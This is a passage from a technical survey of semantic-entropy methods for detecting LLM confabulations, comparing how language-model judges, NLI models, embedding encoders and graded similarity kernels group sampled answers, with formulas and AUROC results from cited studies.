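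Besides these judgments of single pairs, Xia and colleagues had two people and GPT-5.5 judge whether GPT-4o's groupings of ten sampled answers were acceptable. The two people approved 97.5% and 96.5% of the groupings, GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%, and all three approved 88.4%. Each grouping covers 45 pairs of answers, so approval rates this high suggest that serious mistakes were rare.

The figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy, though, because a reviewer may accept a grouping that they would not have produced themselves. The answers were also short replies to factual questions in English, because the prompts asked for only the answer. The judge would have more chances to make mistakes with full sentences that contain several details. Many of the lists may also have been easy to group, since an average of 64% of the answers on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA matched the answer to the first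 wording when the researchers reworded the instructions in ten ways.

### Cost

The usual complaint about language-model judges is that they are expensive, since 90 entailment calls could easily cost more than sampling the ten answers. Ciosek and colleagues say semantic entropy is expensive partly because the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of answers.

Canonical answers and whole-list grouping largely remove this objection. Sampling fewer answers also helps. Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the 2024 method with 59% of the samples on average. Sampling six answers instead of ten cuts the maximum number of entailment calls from 90 to 30.

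Their estimator extracts more information from each sample by treating the probabilities of the meanings as unknown. It starts from a prior, updates it with the number of samples in each cluster, and rules out any distribution that gives a meaning less than the total probability of the distinct strings already seen for it. If the first sample is "Paris" and the model gave that string a probability of 0.9, the meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9. This already suggests that the entropy is low, before any answers have been compared. Sampling continues until the entropy estimate is precise enough, so easy questions use fewer calls than hard ones.

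The advantage is largest when there are few samples. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA and a fixed number of samples per question, the estimator had an AUROC of 0.768 with two samples, compared with 0.699 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the scores were 0.792 and 0.775. The method needs token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. The researchers also used 200 questions from each dataset to estimate how many meanings to expect.

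### Wording and order

A second objection is that the clusters depend on the wording of the prompt. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 answered a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program made a false split, putting answers with the same meaning in different clusters, and the resulting entropy wrongly marked the answer as a likely confabulation.

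The judge applied mutual entailment correctly, but that was the wrong standard for a question where the year was probably enough. A user can tell a general model that matching years are sufficient, whereas with DeBERTa the user would have to change the rule for combining its labels. But a question about the date of a contract might need the opposite instruction. Sensitivity to the prompt is partly useful, because no single level of detail suits every question. It becomes a problem when two prompts intended to have the same meaning produce different clusters. The audit by Xia and colleagues cannot show how often this happens, because every judge worked from the same prompts.

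A language model's verdict on a pair may also depend on the order of the two answers, even though equivalence is symmetric. Asking about each pair in both orders would reveal this, but it takes as many calls as the entailment design. In a whole-list prompt, the first few answers could influence how the judge sorts the rest. A developer can shuffle the list, repeat the call and see which answers stay together. Five shuffles take five calls, half as many as canonical answers need. However, combining the results can lead to the same conflicts as pairwise verdicts, because A may usually appear with B, and B with C, while A and C usually appear apart.

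### A judge with its own answer to the question

Judges have learned answers to many of the questions, and some of those answers are false. A judge that shares the answering model's errors can usually still sort its answers, because sorting mostly does not depend on which answer is true. For example, a judge that would wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia can still match "Sydney" with "It's Sydney" and keep both apart from "Canberra".

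The judge's factual error does harm when the match depends on it. Suppose the question is where the Australian parliament sits, and two of the answers are "Sydney" and "the capital of Australia". A judge that wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital would treat these answers as equivalent and add a correct vote to the wrong cluster. Joining answers with different meanings in this way is called a false merge.

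*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence about judges that disagree with the text they are given. It tested 13 models on marking answers against a reference, and replaced the reference with a false one. A judge following its instructions should accept an answer that matches the false reference and reject one that does not. The false reference was either a random answer of the same type from the same dataset or a plausible mistake written by GPT-5. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions.

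| Judge | True reference, then random false one | True reference, then plausible false one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. Half of the test pairs matched and half did not, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 27.6% of the answers that contradicted the reference. In clustering, a wrong rejection would be a false split and a wrong acceptance would be a false merge.

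When the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy barely dropped. That supports the view that a shared false belief does little damage by itself. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither more detailed instructions nor prompting for step-by-step reasoning solved the problem. However, GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less accuracy than the other judges in the table.

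The experiment tests marking, so it applies to clustering only by analogy. A judge is more likely to draw on its own knowledge when deciding whether an answer is correct than when deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. Sampled answers also resemble the experiment's plausible mistakes more than its random ones, and the plausible mistakes caused smaller drops.

This problem may affect canonical answers more than the other designs. A judge given the question and the reply "The capital is Sydney" could return "Canberra", correcting the answer instead of extracting it. A program can check whether the short answer appears in the original reply, but this will raise false alarms when the judge expands an abbreviation.

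Such errors could even make a clustering method look better than it is. If a well-informed judge fails to match false answers that share a meaning, it splits them into separate clusters, and entropy rises on the questions that the answering model got wrong. AUROC then improves, but the improvement comes from the judge's knowledge of the subject and would vanish on questions that the judge cannot answer either.

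## Grouping answers by distance between embeddings

NLI models and most language-model judges must process two answers together to decide whether they match. An embedding model, or encoder, converts each answer into a vector only once, and a program then compares the vectors with simple arithmetic.

### The case for comparing vectors

Embedding ten answers takes ten passes through the encoder, while bidirectional entailment can take 90 passes through an NLI model. The program may still compare all 45 pairs of embeddings, but each comparison is only a dot product. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026), comparing 20 answers took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question with an NLI model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with an encoder. The gap widens with more answers, and *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) reports a 60-fold speedup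 with 200 answers.

Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so each pair of answers needs only one comparison. Because it varies by degree, it can tolerate small differences that a strict entailment test rejects. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives three examples of pairs of answers for which DeBERTa did not find entailment in both directions. In one pair, both answers say that mitochondria supply cells with energy, but only the second adds "in the body", and their cosine similarity is 0.974. Two descriptions of what happens to heated ice scored 0.893, and two accounts of what mammals have in common, one of which gives humans and dogs as examples, scored 0.927.

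Such rejections can change the entropy a lot. Abdaljalil and colleagues clustered six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three answers were Earth (one with "I think"), two were Saturn (one adding that it is not Earth), and one was Mars. Embedding clustering put them into three groups, which gives a discrete semantic entropy of 1.01 nats. Bidirectional entailment put them into five groups, which gives 1.56 nats, although the answers were only three different planets.

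An encoder that overlooks harmless differences between answers may also overlook important ones. Grewal and colleagues used the average similarity of five answers as a confidence score, without forming clusters, and compared it with semantic entropy on NQ-Open. At the best cut-off for each method, their score accepted 74–78% of the right answers from three models, compared with 56–67% for semantic entropy. But their score also accepted 22–33% of the wrong answers, compared with 17–23% for semantic entropy.

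### From vectors to clusters

Most methods follow the same steps.

1. Take each answer, either alone or with the question in front.
2. Pass it through the encoder to get a vector.
3. Scale the vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity.
4. Compute the similarities between vectors.
5. Run a clustering algorithm on the results.

The last step needs care because matches based on a threshold need not be transitive, as with the river lengths. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have vectors at angles of 0°, 18° and 40° in a plane. The similarity is 0.95 for A and B, 0.93 for B and C, and 0.77 for A and C. With a threshold of 0.8, B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match each other.

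*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) links every pair of answers whose similarity reaches a threshold and treats each connected set of answers as a cluster. If answer A matches B and B matches C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C do not match.

Agglomerative clustering gives more control because the user chooses the linkage, which is the rule for measuring how close two clusters are. The algorithm starts with every answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are close enough. Single linkage compares the clusters' most similar members, so it gives the same result as connecting all matching pairs. Complete linkage compares their least similar members and would keep C apart from A and B, because the similarity between A and C is only 0.77. Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs between the two clusters, which here is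 (0.93 + 0.77)/2 = 0.85, so C joins at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Abdaljalil and colleagues chose average linkage because single linkage can join unrelated clusters and complete linkage is too sensitive to outliers.

DBSCAN instead finds dense regions, growing a cluster from any point that has enough neighbours within a set radius. It can label isolated points as noise. This suits messy data better than sampled answers, because an answer that appears only once is still a distinct answer and should raise the entropy. On TriviaQA with LLaMA 2 13B, Abdaljalil and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.814 with agglomerative clustering, 0.796 with DBSCAN and 0.726 with OPTICS, a related algorithm that allows clusters to differ in density.

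K-medoids requires the number of clusters, K, in advance. It picks K of the answers as centres, called medoids, assigns every other answer to the nearest one, and changes the medoids until the distances within clusters stop shrinking. Because each medoid is an actual answer, a person can read it to see what the cluster is about. K-means works similarly, but its centres are averages of vectors and may not correspond to any answer.

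### Setting the threshold or the number of clusters

A similarity threshold that is too low causes false merges, and one that is too high causes false splits. No threshold is right for every encoder, because one encoder may give most pairs of sentences a similarity above 0.8 while another gives them a wider range of similarities.

Researchers have set the threshold in several ways. *SINdex* uses 0.95, after tests in which AUROC rose as the threshold increased from 0.70 to 0.95 and then fell. Gautam and colleagues search between 0.80 and 0.99 for the value with the highest AUROC. Unlike bidirectional entailment, both methods need questions with answers already marked right or wrong. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses native speakers' judgments to choose a threshold of 0.75 for a multilingual encoder. This ties the threshold to meaning, whereas choosing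 it by AUROC may favour clusters that predict errors well for some other reason.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these choices matter. Its method clusters nine answers from a model and turns the clusters into the options of a multiple-choice question. The model answers that question, and the probability it gives to its original answer is its confidence. The researchers changed only the clustering step and tested seven models. These are the average AUROCs, with embeddings from an MPNet sentence encoder.

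| Clustering | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.932 | 0.841 |
| Similarity threshold 0.2 | 0.908 | 0.818 |
| Similarity threshold 0.4 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Similarity threshold 0.6 | 0.930 | 0.816 |
| Similarity threshold 0.8 | 0.926 | 0.805 |
| K-means, 2 clusters | 0.881 | 0.759 |
| K-means, 3 clusters | 0.889 | 0.751 |
| K-means, 4 clusters | 0.892 | 0.751 |
| No clustering | 0.895 | 0.761 |

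With the best threshold, clustering by embedding distance nearly matched the NLI model on TriviaQA but trailed it by about 0.02 on Natural Questions, where a lower threshold worked best. Fixing the number of clusters did no better than leaving the answers unclustered. That makes sense, because K-means with two clusters splits nine answers even when they all agree, and has to merge different meanings when the answers express three.

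The NLI rule in this experiment was also more lenient than mutual entailment. It merged any two answers unless the model labeled them contradictory in either direction, so extra detail alone would not separate them.

### Choosing the number of clusters for each question

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, use K-medoids but choose K separately for each question. They put the question in front of each answer and encode the pair with SimCSE, an encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They then try each K from 2 upwards and use three rules to choose one.

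The Davies–Bouldin index measures how well separated the clusters are:

DB = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ.

Here Sᵢ is the spread of cluster i and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between clusters i and j. The index is low when clusters are tight and far apart. Because this average can be low even when one cluster is loose, a second rule rejects any grouping in which the mean distance from a cluster's members to its medoid exceeds a limit. An elbow rule then stops adding clusters once the index is improving much more slowly than before. If there is no such point, the program uses the K with the lowest index.

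Limits on looseness between 0.10 and 0.25 worked best. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so these limits correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.995 and 0.97. These limits are very strict, but every input to the encoder begins with the same question, which raises all the similarities.

Once the clusters are fixed, the program computes semantic entropy from the token probabilities as before. The researchers tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on the five datasets that Farquhar and colleagues used, with ten samples per question. The new method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations and beat semantic entropy with DeBERTa in 16. But its average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.791 compared with 0.786 for semantic entropy, and the individual scores have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. The method also had a tuning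 advantage because the researchers chose its two limits by cross-validation for each model and dataset. It lost to semantic entropy on SVAMP, the arithmetic dataset, with three of the four models.

These results support the claim that embeddings can replace the NLI model without much loss, but they don't show a clear improvement. The procedure also allows a single cluster only if all the vectors are practically identical, so ten answers that name Canberra in three different wordings must form at least two clusters, even though they mean the same thing. This is less of a problem with short answers, since many of them will be identical.

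*SINdex* reports larger gains, with an average AUROC of 0.845 over four models and four datasets, compared with 0.788 for semantic entropy. But Abdaljalil and colleagues counted an answer as right if the similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's was above 0.95, the same encoder and threshold they used for clustering. If the encoder separates two wordings of a right answer, it may both raise the entropy and mark the answer wrong, which makes the method look better than it is. Their score also multiplies each cluster's share of the answers by the average similarity inside the cluster, so the gain does not come from the clustering alone.

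### Short labels and full sentences

*HEDGE* compares the two kinds of clustering on questions about medical images. Gautam and colleagues gave three vision-language models 451 questions about radiology scans and 500 about endoscopy images. They asked for answers in four styles, from bare labels to full sentences, and clustered the answers with and without the question in front. A larger language model graded the answers.

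They conclude that neither kind of clustering is better overall. For semantic entropy, however, the NLI model did better in 35 of the 48 comparisons, even though only the embedding method had a tuned threshold. The style of the answers made a clear difference. Embeddings did better in seven of the 12 comparisons on bare labels and in none of the 12 on single sentences. Two sentences about the same scan share most of their words even when their conclusions differ, so an encoder has less to distinguish them by.

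Embedding the question along with each answer can raise or lower AUROC. With bare labels from Qwen2.5-VL on the radiology questions, adding the question lowered the AUROC of embedding clusters from 0.778 to 0.651, while the NLI model scored about 0.77 both ways. With LLaVA-Med on the endoscopy questions, adding it raised the embedding score from 0.650 to 0.706. A short label like "yes" means little without the question, but a long question shared by all the answers makes their vectors more alike.

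### Same topic, different facts

Encoders learn from general text which sentences are about similar things. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid" have the same topic and structure, so a general encoder places them close together even though they contradict each other. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), which also clusters embeddings, acknowledges that the approach depends on an encoder that can distinguish meaning from surface variation.

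Hoche and colleagues measured how badly existing tools do this. They built four sets of answer pairs from NQ-Open questions and Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and recorded each tool's average score on each set. A good comparison should give a low score to the first two sets in the table and a high score to the other two. The last column gives the scores of an encoder they trained themselves.

| Pairs | Same answer? | Existing tool | Trained encoder |
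|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 right answers, each with a copy in which only the key fact is false | No | General encoder: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 491 pairs of a right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | No | Llama's internal state: 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 pairs of the shortest and longest right answer to a question | Yes | NLI model: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 right answers in sentences, each with the bare reference answer | Yes | NLI model: 0.27; general encoder: 0.36 | 0.57 |

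The general encoder had the most damaging scores, averaging 0.91 for answers that contradict each other and 0.36 for a sentence and the short answer it contains. A threshold low enough to accept most of the true matches would also accept nearly all the contradictions, so tuning it cannot separate the two when a sample mixes short and long answers.

The test of internal states concerns methods that take an embedding from the answering model itself. Llama processes text from left to right, and Hoche and colleagues used its state at the last word as the embedding, so a shared ending such as "played the role in the film" can affect the embedding more than the actor's name at the start. This set has only 491 pairs because suitable ones were rare.

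The NLI scores are harder to interpret because the longest right answers often contain extra facts, such as the year in which Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. As in the BSkyB example, the low score is then evidence of a weakness in mutual entailment more than in the model.

### Combining strings, embeddings and entailment

One response is to rely on the encoder only when two answers are very similar and to use an NLI model for the other pairs. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in four stages.

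1. Merge identical strings.
2. Merge answers with a cosine similarity above 0.92.
3. Give each remaining pair an NLI score. In the strict version, this is the average entailment probability over both directions, or zero if either direction looks contradictory. Merge the pair if the score is at least 0.8.
4. Reconsider pairs near the NLI threshold, and split or merge clusters if that clearly improves the overall fit.

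The last stage measures fit as an energy, where lower is better. Two answers in the same cluster add less energy if they are similar and entail each other, and two answers in different clusters add less if they contradict each other. The program accepts a change only if it lowers the total energy by more than 0.1.

The full method also asks each question in three paraphrased forms, but the researchers tested the clustering separately. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy on 500 questions from each dataset.

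| Questions | Model | NLI clustering | Hybrid clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.870 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| SQuAD without the passage | Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.801 |
| SQuAD without the passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| SQuAD with the passage | Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.730 |
| SQuAD with the passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.706 |

The hybrid improved every result, and the gains were largest when the model had the passage. Adding the paraphrased questions further raised Qwen3-14B's score on TriviaQA to 0.887, but changed Llama3-8B's score by only 0.001.

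If an encoder gives two contradictory answers a similarity above 0.92, they merge before the NLI model compares them. The last stage does not recheck the pair, because it covers only pairs with a low contradiction score. Such merges could happen often when answers are full sentences, since the general encoder that Hoche and colleagues tested gave near-copies with a false fact an average similarity of 0.91.

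### Training an encoder to compare answers

Hoche and colleagues changed the encoder. They argue that researchers have put most of their effort into new ways of turning comparisons into a score, and have borrowed the comparison methods from tools built for other tasks.

The encoder takes the question and one answer together as input, so the vector can reflect the question as well as the answer. It averages the vectors of all the tokens in the combined text and scales the result to length 1. Each answer still needs only one pass through the encoder.

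For training data, they sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions, and Qwen2.5-32B marked every answer against the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. A training example is a triplet of answers to the same question: a right answer a (the anchor), another right answer p (the positive) and a wrong answer n (the negative). The loss for one triplet is

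L = max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2).

The loss is zero when the anchor's similarity to the other right answer exceeds its similarity to the wrong one by at least 0.2, the margin. If the similarities are 0.95 to the right answer and 0.91 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.91 − 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.16, and training widens the gap between the two similarities.

This setup assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, so no one has to label pairs of answers as equivalent. The assumption holds for "Who wrote this book?" but fails for "Name a moon of Jupiter", where "Io" and "Europa" are both right. The setup also trains the encoder to ignore extra detail, even where the user needs it.

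Training needs wrong answers to the same question as negative examples. They share the anchor's topic and often its wording, so the encoder can separate them from it only by the fact that answers the question. Scoring the spread of the vectors directly gave an average AUROC of 0.679 with the untrained encoder and 0.759 after full training. The average was 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, and it fell to 0.650 with no negatives. The choice of starting encoder mattered much less, since six different ones finished between 0.750 and 0.759.

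The researchers then used the trained encoder in existing methods without changing how those methods compute their scores. They tested three text models and three vision-language models, each on three datasets, with 20 samples per question. None of these models or datasets was used to train the encoder. The table gives average AUROCs over the 18 model-dataset combinations.

| Method | Original comparison | Trained encoder |
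|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Best method without clusters | 0.682 | 0.759 |

The trained encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons, which covered seven methods on 18 combinations. Both forms of semantic entropy improved every time. Three of the six losses were for a method that uses token probabilities from a single answer and forms no clusters. The other three were for scores computed from degrees of similarity, on a set of deliberately difficult image questions.

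The program merged answers with a similarity above 0.5, a threshold the researchers fixed in advance. Discrete semantic entropy would have scored 0.656 with a threshold of 0.3 and 0.751 with 0.7, the highest threshold they tried. Even a poor threshold beat the NLI model's 0.612, but a trained encoder still needs a well-chosen threshold.

The size of the gain depends on an unusually weak baseline. Semantic entropy with the NLI model scored only 0.577 on TriviaQA and 0.488, slightly worse than chance, on WebQuestions. Farquhar and colleagues had found an average of 0.79. Hoche and colleagues put no limit on the length or form of answers, and mutual entailment makes the most false splits on long answers with varying details. On HotpotQA, where the baseline was stronger, the encoder raised the score from 0.674 to 0.725. The experiments do not include a language-model judge, which could also have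 ignored the extra details if told to, so they do not show whether the encoder is more accurate than a judge or only uses less compute.

### Wrong answers that mean the same

Hoche and colleagues included no matching pairs of two wrong answers in the training data, because two wrong answers may be wrong in different ways and the encoder would learn to merge "Madrid" with "Rome". But without such pairs, the encoder might learn to gather right answers together and scatter wrong ones. That would inflate AUROC, just as a well-informed judge does when it splits up false answers with the same meaning.

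The researchers reply that the encoder never receives a label for right or wrong, and that the loss depends only on similarities between answers. This is true, but the risk remains because correctness determines which answers the loss pulls together. In their example, the encoder gave a similarity of 0.975 to two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France, and 0.980 to two sentences naming Madrid. Clustering needs high scores like these for answers that share a meaning, but the example covers only one question, and each pair uses nearly the same words in a different order. Comparing the single word "Madrid" with a long sentence that names it would be a harder test.

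Two other results give better evidence. The encoder also helped with questions about images, although it reads only text and so usually cannot tell which answer is right. Semantic entropy's score rose from 0.643 to 0.733 on OKVQA, where questions require outside knowledge as well as the image, and by about 0.03 on the other two image datasets. A version trained on the answers without the question averaged 0.742, not far below the full version's 0.759. That version could still recognise some false statements, because full sentences often repeat the question, but short answers would give it little information for doing so.

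Knowledge of the right answers may still explain part of the gain on text. Semantic entropy improved by 0.26 on TriviaQA and 0.23 on WebQuestions, much more than on any image dataset, though longer and more varied answers could also explain the larger gains. A direct test would be to replace the 1,000 pairs of short and long right answers with pairs of short and long wrong answers that share a meaning, and check whether the average similarity stays near 0.80.

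## Scoring degrees of similarity without forming clusters

Clustering reduces each comparison of two answers to a yes or a no. A program can instead keep the degrees of similarity and compute an uncertainty score from all of them.

### The case against a yes-or-no cut

A strict entailment test treats all mismatches alike, as the answers about Einstein's birthplace showed. If one sample says that a painter was born in Paris, the test separates that answer from "a city in France", which is only vaguer, just as it does from "Lyon", which contradicts it. *Generating with Confidence* gives a similar example, a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, where the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply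 as from "house".

*Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) also criticizes counting clusters because it ignores partial overlap in meaning. Counting clusters loses more of this information as answers get longer. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini gave answers of 4.1 and 4.9 words on average, compared with 2.3 for Llama2-7B, and that longer answers formed more clusters. If each of ten answers forms its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, however similar the answers are.

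Similar answers can still contradict each other, though. Nikitin and colleagues let their measure cover relatedness in general, which includes opposites. In their illustration, a model that answers "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace" should be assigned lower uncertainty than one whose answers are unrelated. But if the question asks who proved a theorem, those two answers contradict each other, and a score that treats them as near-agreement is wrong.

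### Three scores and how to compute them

All three scores start from a table W of pairwise similarities, where wᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j. *Generating with Confidence* sets wᵢⱼ to the average of the NLI model's entailment probabilities in the two directions. If the probability that "Paris" entails "a city in France" is 1 and the probability of the reverse is 0, their similarity is 0.5.

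**The spectral count** estimates how many meanings the answers express, and need not be a whole number. Let Dᵢ be the sum of row i of W, including the answer's similarity of 1 to itself, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these sums. The normalised graph Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

and the score is

U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ),

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own axes. If no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the sum simplifies to Σᵢ 1/Dᵢ. An answer with one exact match and no other similarity has Dᵢ = 2, so it contributes half a meaning, and its match contributes the other half.

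**Kernel Language Entropy** treats the answers as points in a network and measures how easily heat would spread between them.

1. Score each direction of each pair as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the two scores to get wᵢⱼ.
2. Form the ordinary Laplacian, L = D − W.
3. Compute the heat kernel, K = e^(−tL). Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the amount of heat that reaches answer j after time t if one unit starts at answer i.
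4. Divide each Kᵢⱼ by n√(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ), where n is the number of answers, so that the eigenvalues λₖ of the new matrix sum to 1.
5. Compute the von Neumann entropy, −Σₖ λₖ ln λₖ.

The last formula comes from quantum physics, where it measures the uncertainty of a mixture of states. It is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of cluster shares.

**Semantic Nearest Neighbour Entropy (SNNE)** needs no eigenvalues:

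SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(fᵢⱼ/τ).

Here fᵢⱼ is any measure of similarity. The inner sum is large when answer i has close neighbours, and the minus sign makes isolated answers raise the score. A small value of the setting τ emphasises the most similar pairs and a large one spreads the weight more evenly, as *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) explains in applying SNNE to sampled continuations of unfinished speech.

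The table compares the scores on four sets of three answers. The scores are for an NLI model that is certain of every label, with t = 0.3 and τ = 1. The similarities are 1 for identical answers, 0.5 for "Paris" and "a city in France", and 0 for two different cities. The corresponding weights in Kernel Language Entropy are 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Spectral count | Kernel Language Entropy | SNNE |
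|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Paris, Paris | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | −2.10 |
| Paris, Paris, a city in France | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.83 | −1.90 |
| Paris, Paris, Lyon | 0.64 | 2.0 | 1.00 | −1.76 |
| Paris, Lyon, Nice | 1.10 | 3.0 | 1.10 | −1.55 |

In the second row, W has row sums of 2.5, 2.5 and 2, so the spectral count is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. For Kernel Language Entropy, the Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 4.5 and 5.5. The rescaled kernel has eigenvalues of about 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14, which give an entropy of 0.83. For SNNE, the inner sums are 7.09, 7.09 and 6.02, and the average of their logarithms is 1.90. Discrete semantic entropy is the same for the second and third rows, but each of the other scores indicates more uncertainty for the third.

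### When the scores turn back into clusters

If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the matches are transitive, the spectral count is exactly the number of clusters. Each answer in a cluster of four, for example, contributes a quarter, so the cluster adds one to the count. *Position* (2026) therefore describes the method as implicit clustering. But it differs from ordinary clustering when the matches are not transitive, even if every judgment is yes or no. For the river lengths of 1,000, 1,040 and 1,080 km, where only neighbouring estimates match, the greedy algorithm found one cluster or two depending on the order of the answers, while the spectral count is 1.5 in any order.

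Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any clustering, there is a kernel whose entropy equals the semantic entropy. Its entry for each pair within a cluster is the cluster's probability divided by its size, and all other entries are 0. For "Paris, Paris, Lyon", the eigenvalues are 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64. As t grows, the entropy of the heat kernel approaches the same value, because heat spreads evenly within a cluster and never leaves it. But if all the answers have some connection, as in the row with "a city in France", the entropy approaches zero instead.

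Nguyen and colleagues prove that SNNE equals discrete semantic entropy when fᵢⱼ is τ ln(1/n) for answers in the same cluster and minus infinity for answers in different clusters. No ordinary similarity measure returns these values, but if similarity is 1 within clusters and 0 between them, and τ is very small, SNNE differs from discrete semantic entropy only by a constant. It therefore ranks questions the same way and has the same AUROC.

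These results show that the graded scores can express everything the clustered ones can. The researchers ran their experiments with other settings, so the results do not show that the graded scores predict errors better.

### Do degrees help find wrong answers?

*Generating with Confidence* directly compares its spectral count with a plain count of clusters, using the same NLI model for both. It scores them by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the average accuracy on the remaining questions as a program discards more and more of the uncertain ones. The spectral count beat the cluster count in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. With GPT-3.5 on CoQA, the spectral count scored 88.8% and the cluster count 80.7%. The spectral count also beat semantic entropy in seven of the nine combinations where token probabilities were available.

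Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five datasets, and the heat kernel was the best version of their method overall. Its average AUROC across the datasets was 0.79 for Llama 2 70B Chat, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the same heat-kernel method did worse than discrete semantic entropy on newer models, while SNNE did better than both. They also reported gains for SNNE on summaries and translations, where long outputs rarely entail each other.

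McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest ranking, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They compared 11 methods on five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, with ten samples per question. For each model and dataset, they simulated 100 matches between each pair of methods, drawing each method's AUROC from within its margin of error. They used the wins and losses to estimate each method's strength and a 95% interval for its rank.

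Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, ran a later comparison on four models and four datasets. Their own method lets an answer belong partly to several groups. It combines embedding and NLI similarities, gives each answer membership fractions that sum to 1, and represents each group by a weighted sum of its members' embeddings. It then computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those vectors. They use Rényi entropy,

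(1/(1 − α)) ln Σₖ λₖ^α,

in which a larger α gives more weight to the dominant meanings. As α approaches 1, it becomes the von Neumann entropy.

The ranks below are McCabe and colleagues', and the AUROCs are averages over all of Li and Du's models and datasets.

| Method | Rank among 11 (95% interval) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral count | 1–3 | 0.782 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 1–3 | 0.808 |
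| String entropy | 3–4 | not tested |
| SNNE | 6 | not tested |
| Semantic entropy | 7–11 | 0.800 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 7–11 | 0.797 |
| Number of clusters | 7–11 | 0.791 |
| Average pairwise similarity | not tested | 0.814 |
| Soft communities | not tested | 0.819 |

Kernel Language Entropy beats semantic entropy in both comparisons, but the spectral count does not. It ranks near the top in one and below even the plain cluster count in the other. The comparisons may differ because McCabe and colleagues asked for complete sentences, which give a strict entailment test more chances to split matching answers. Differences in marking may also matter. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, warn that papers define a correct answer differently and then compare results as if the definitions were the same.

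String entropy ranked surprisingly high, given that it ignores meaning. This fits the weak results for semantic entropy on small recent models, and it suggests that clustering did poorly in this test for reasons beyond discarding degrees of similarity.

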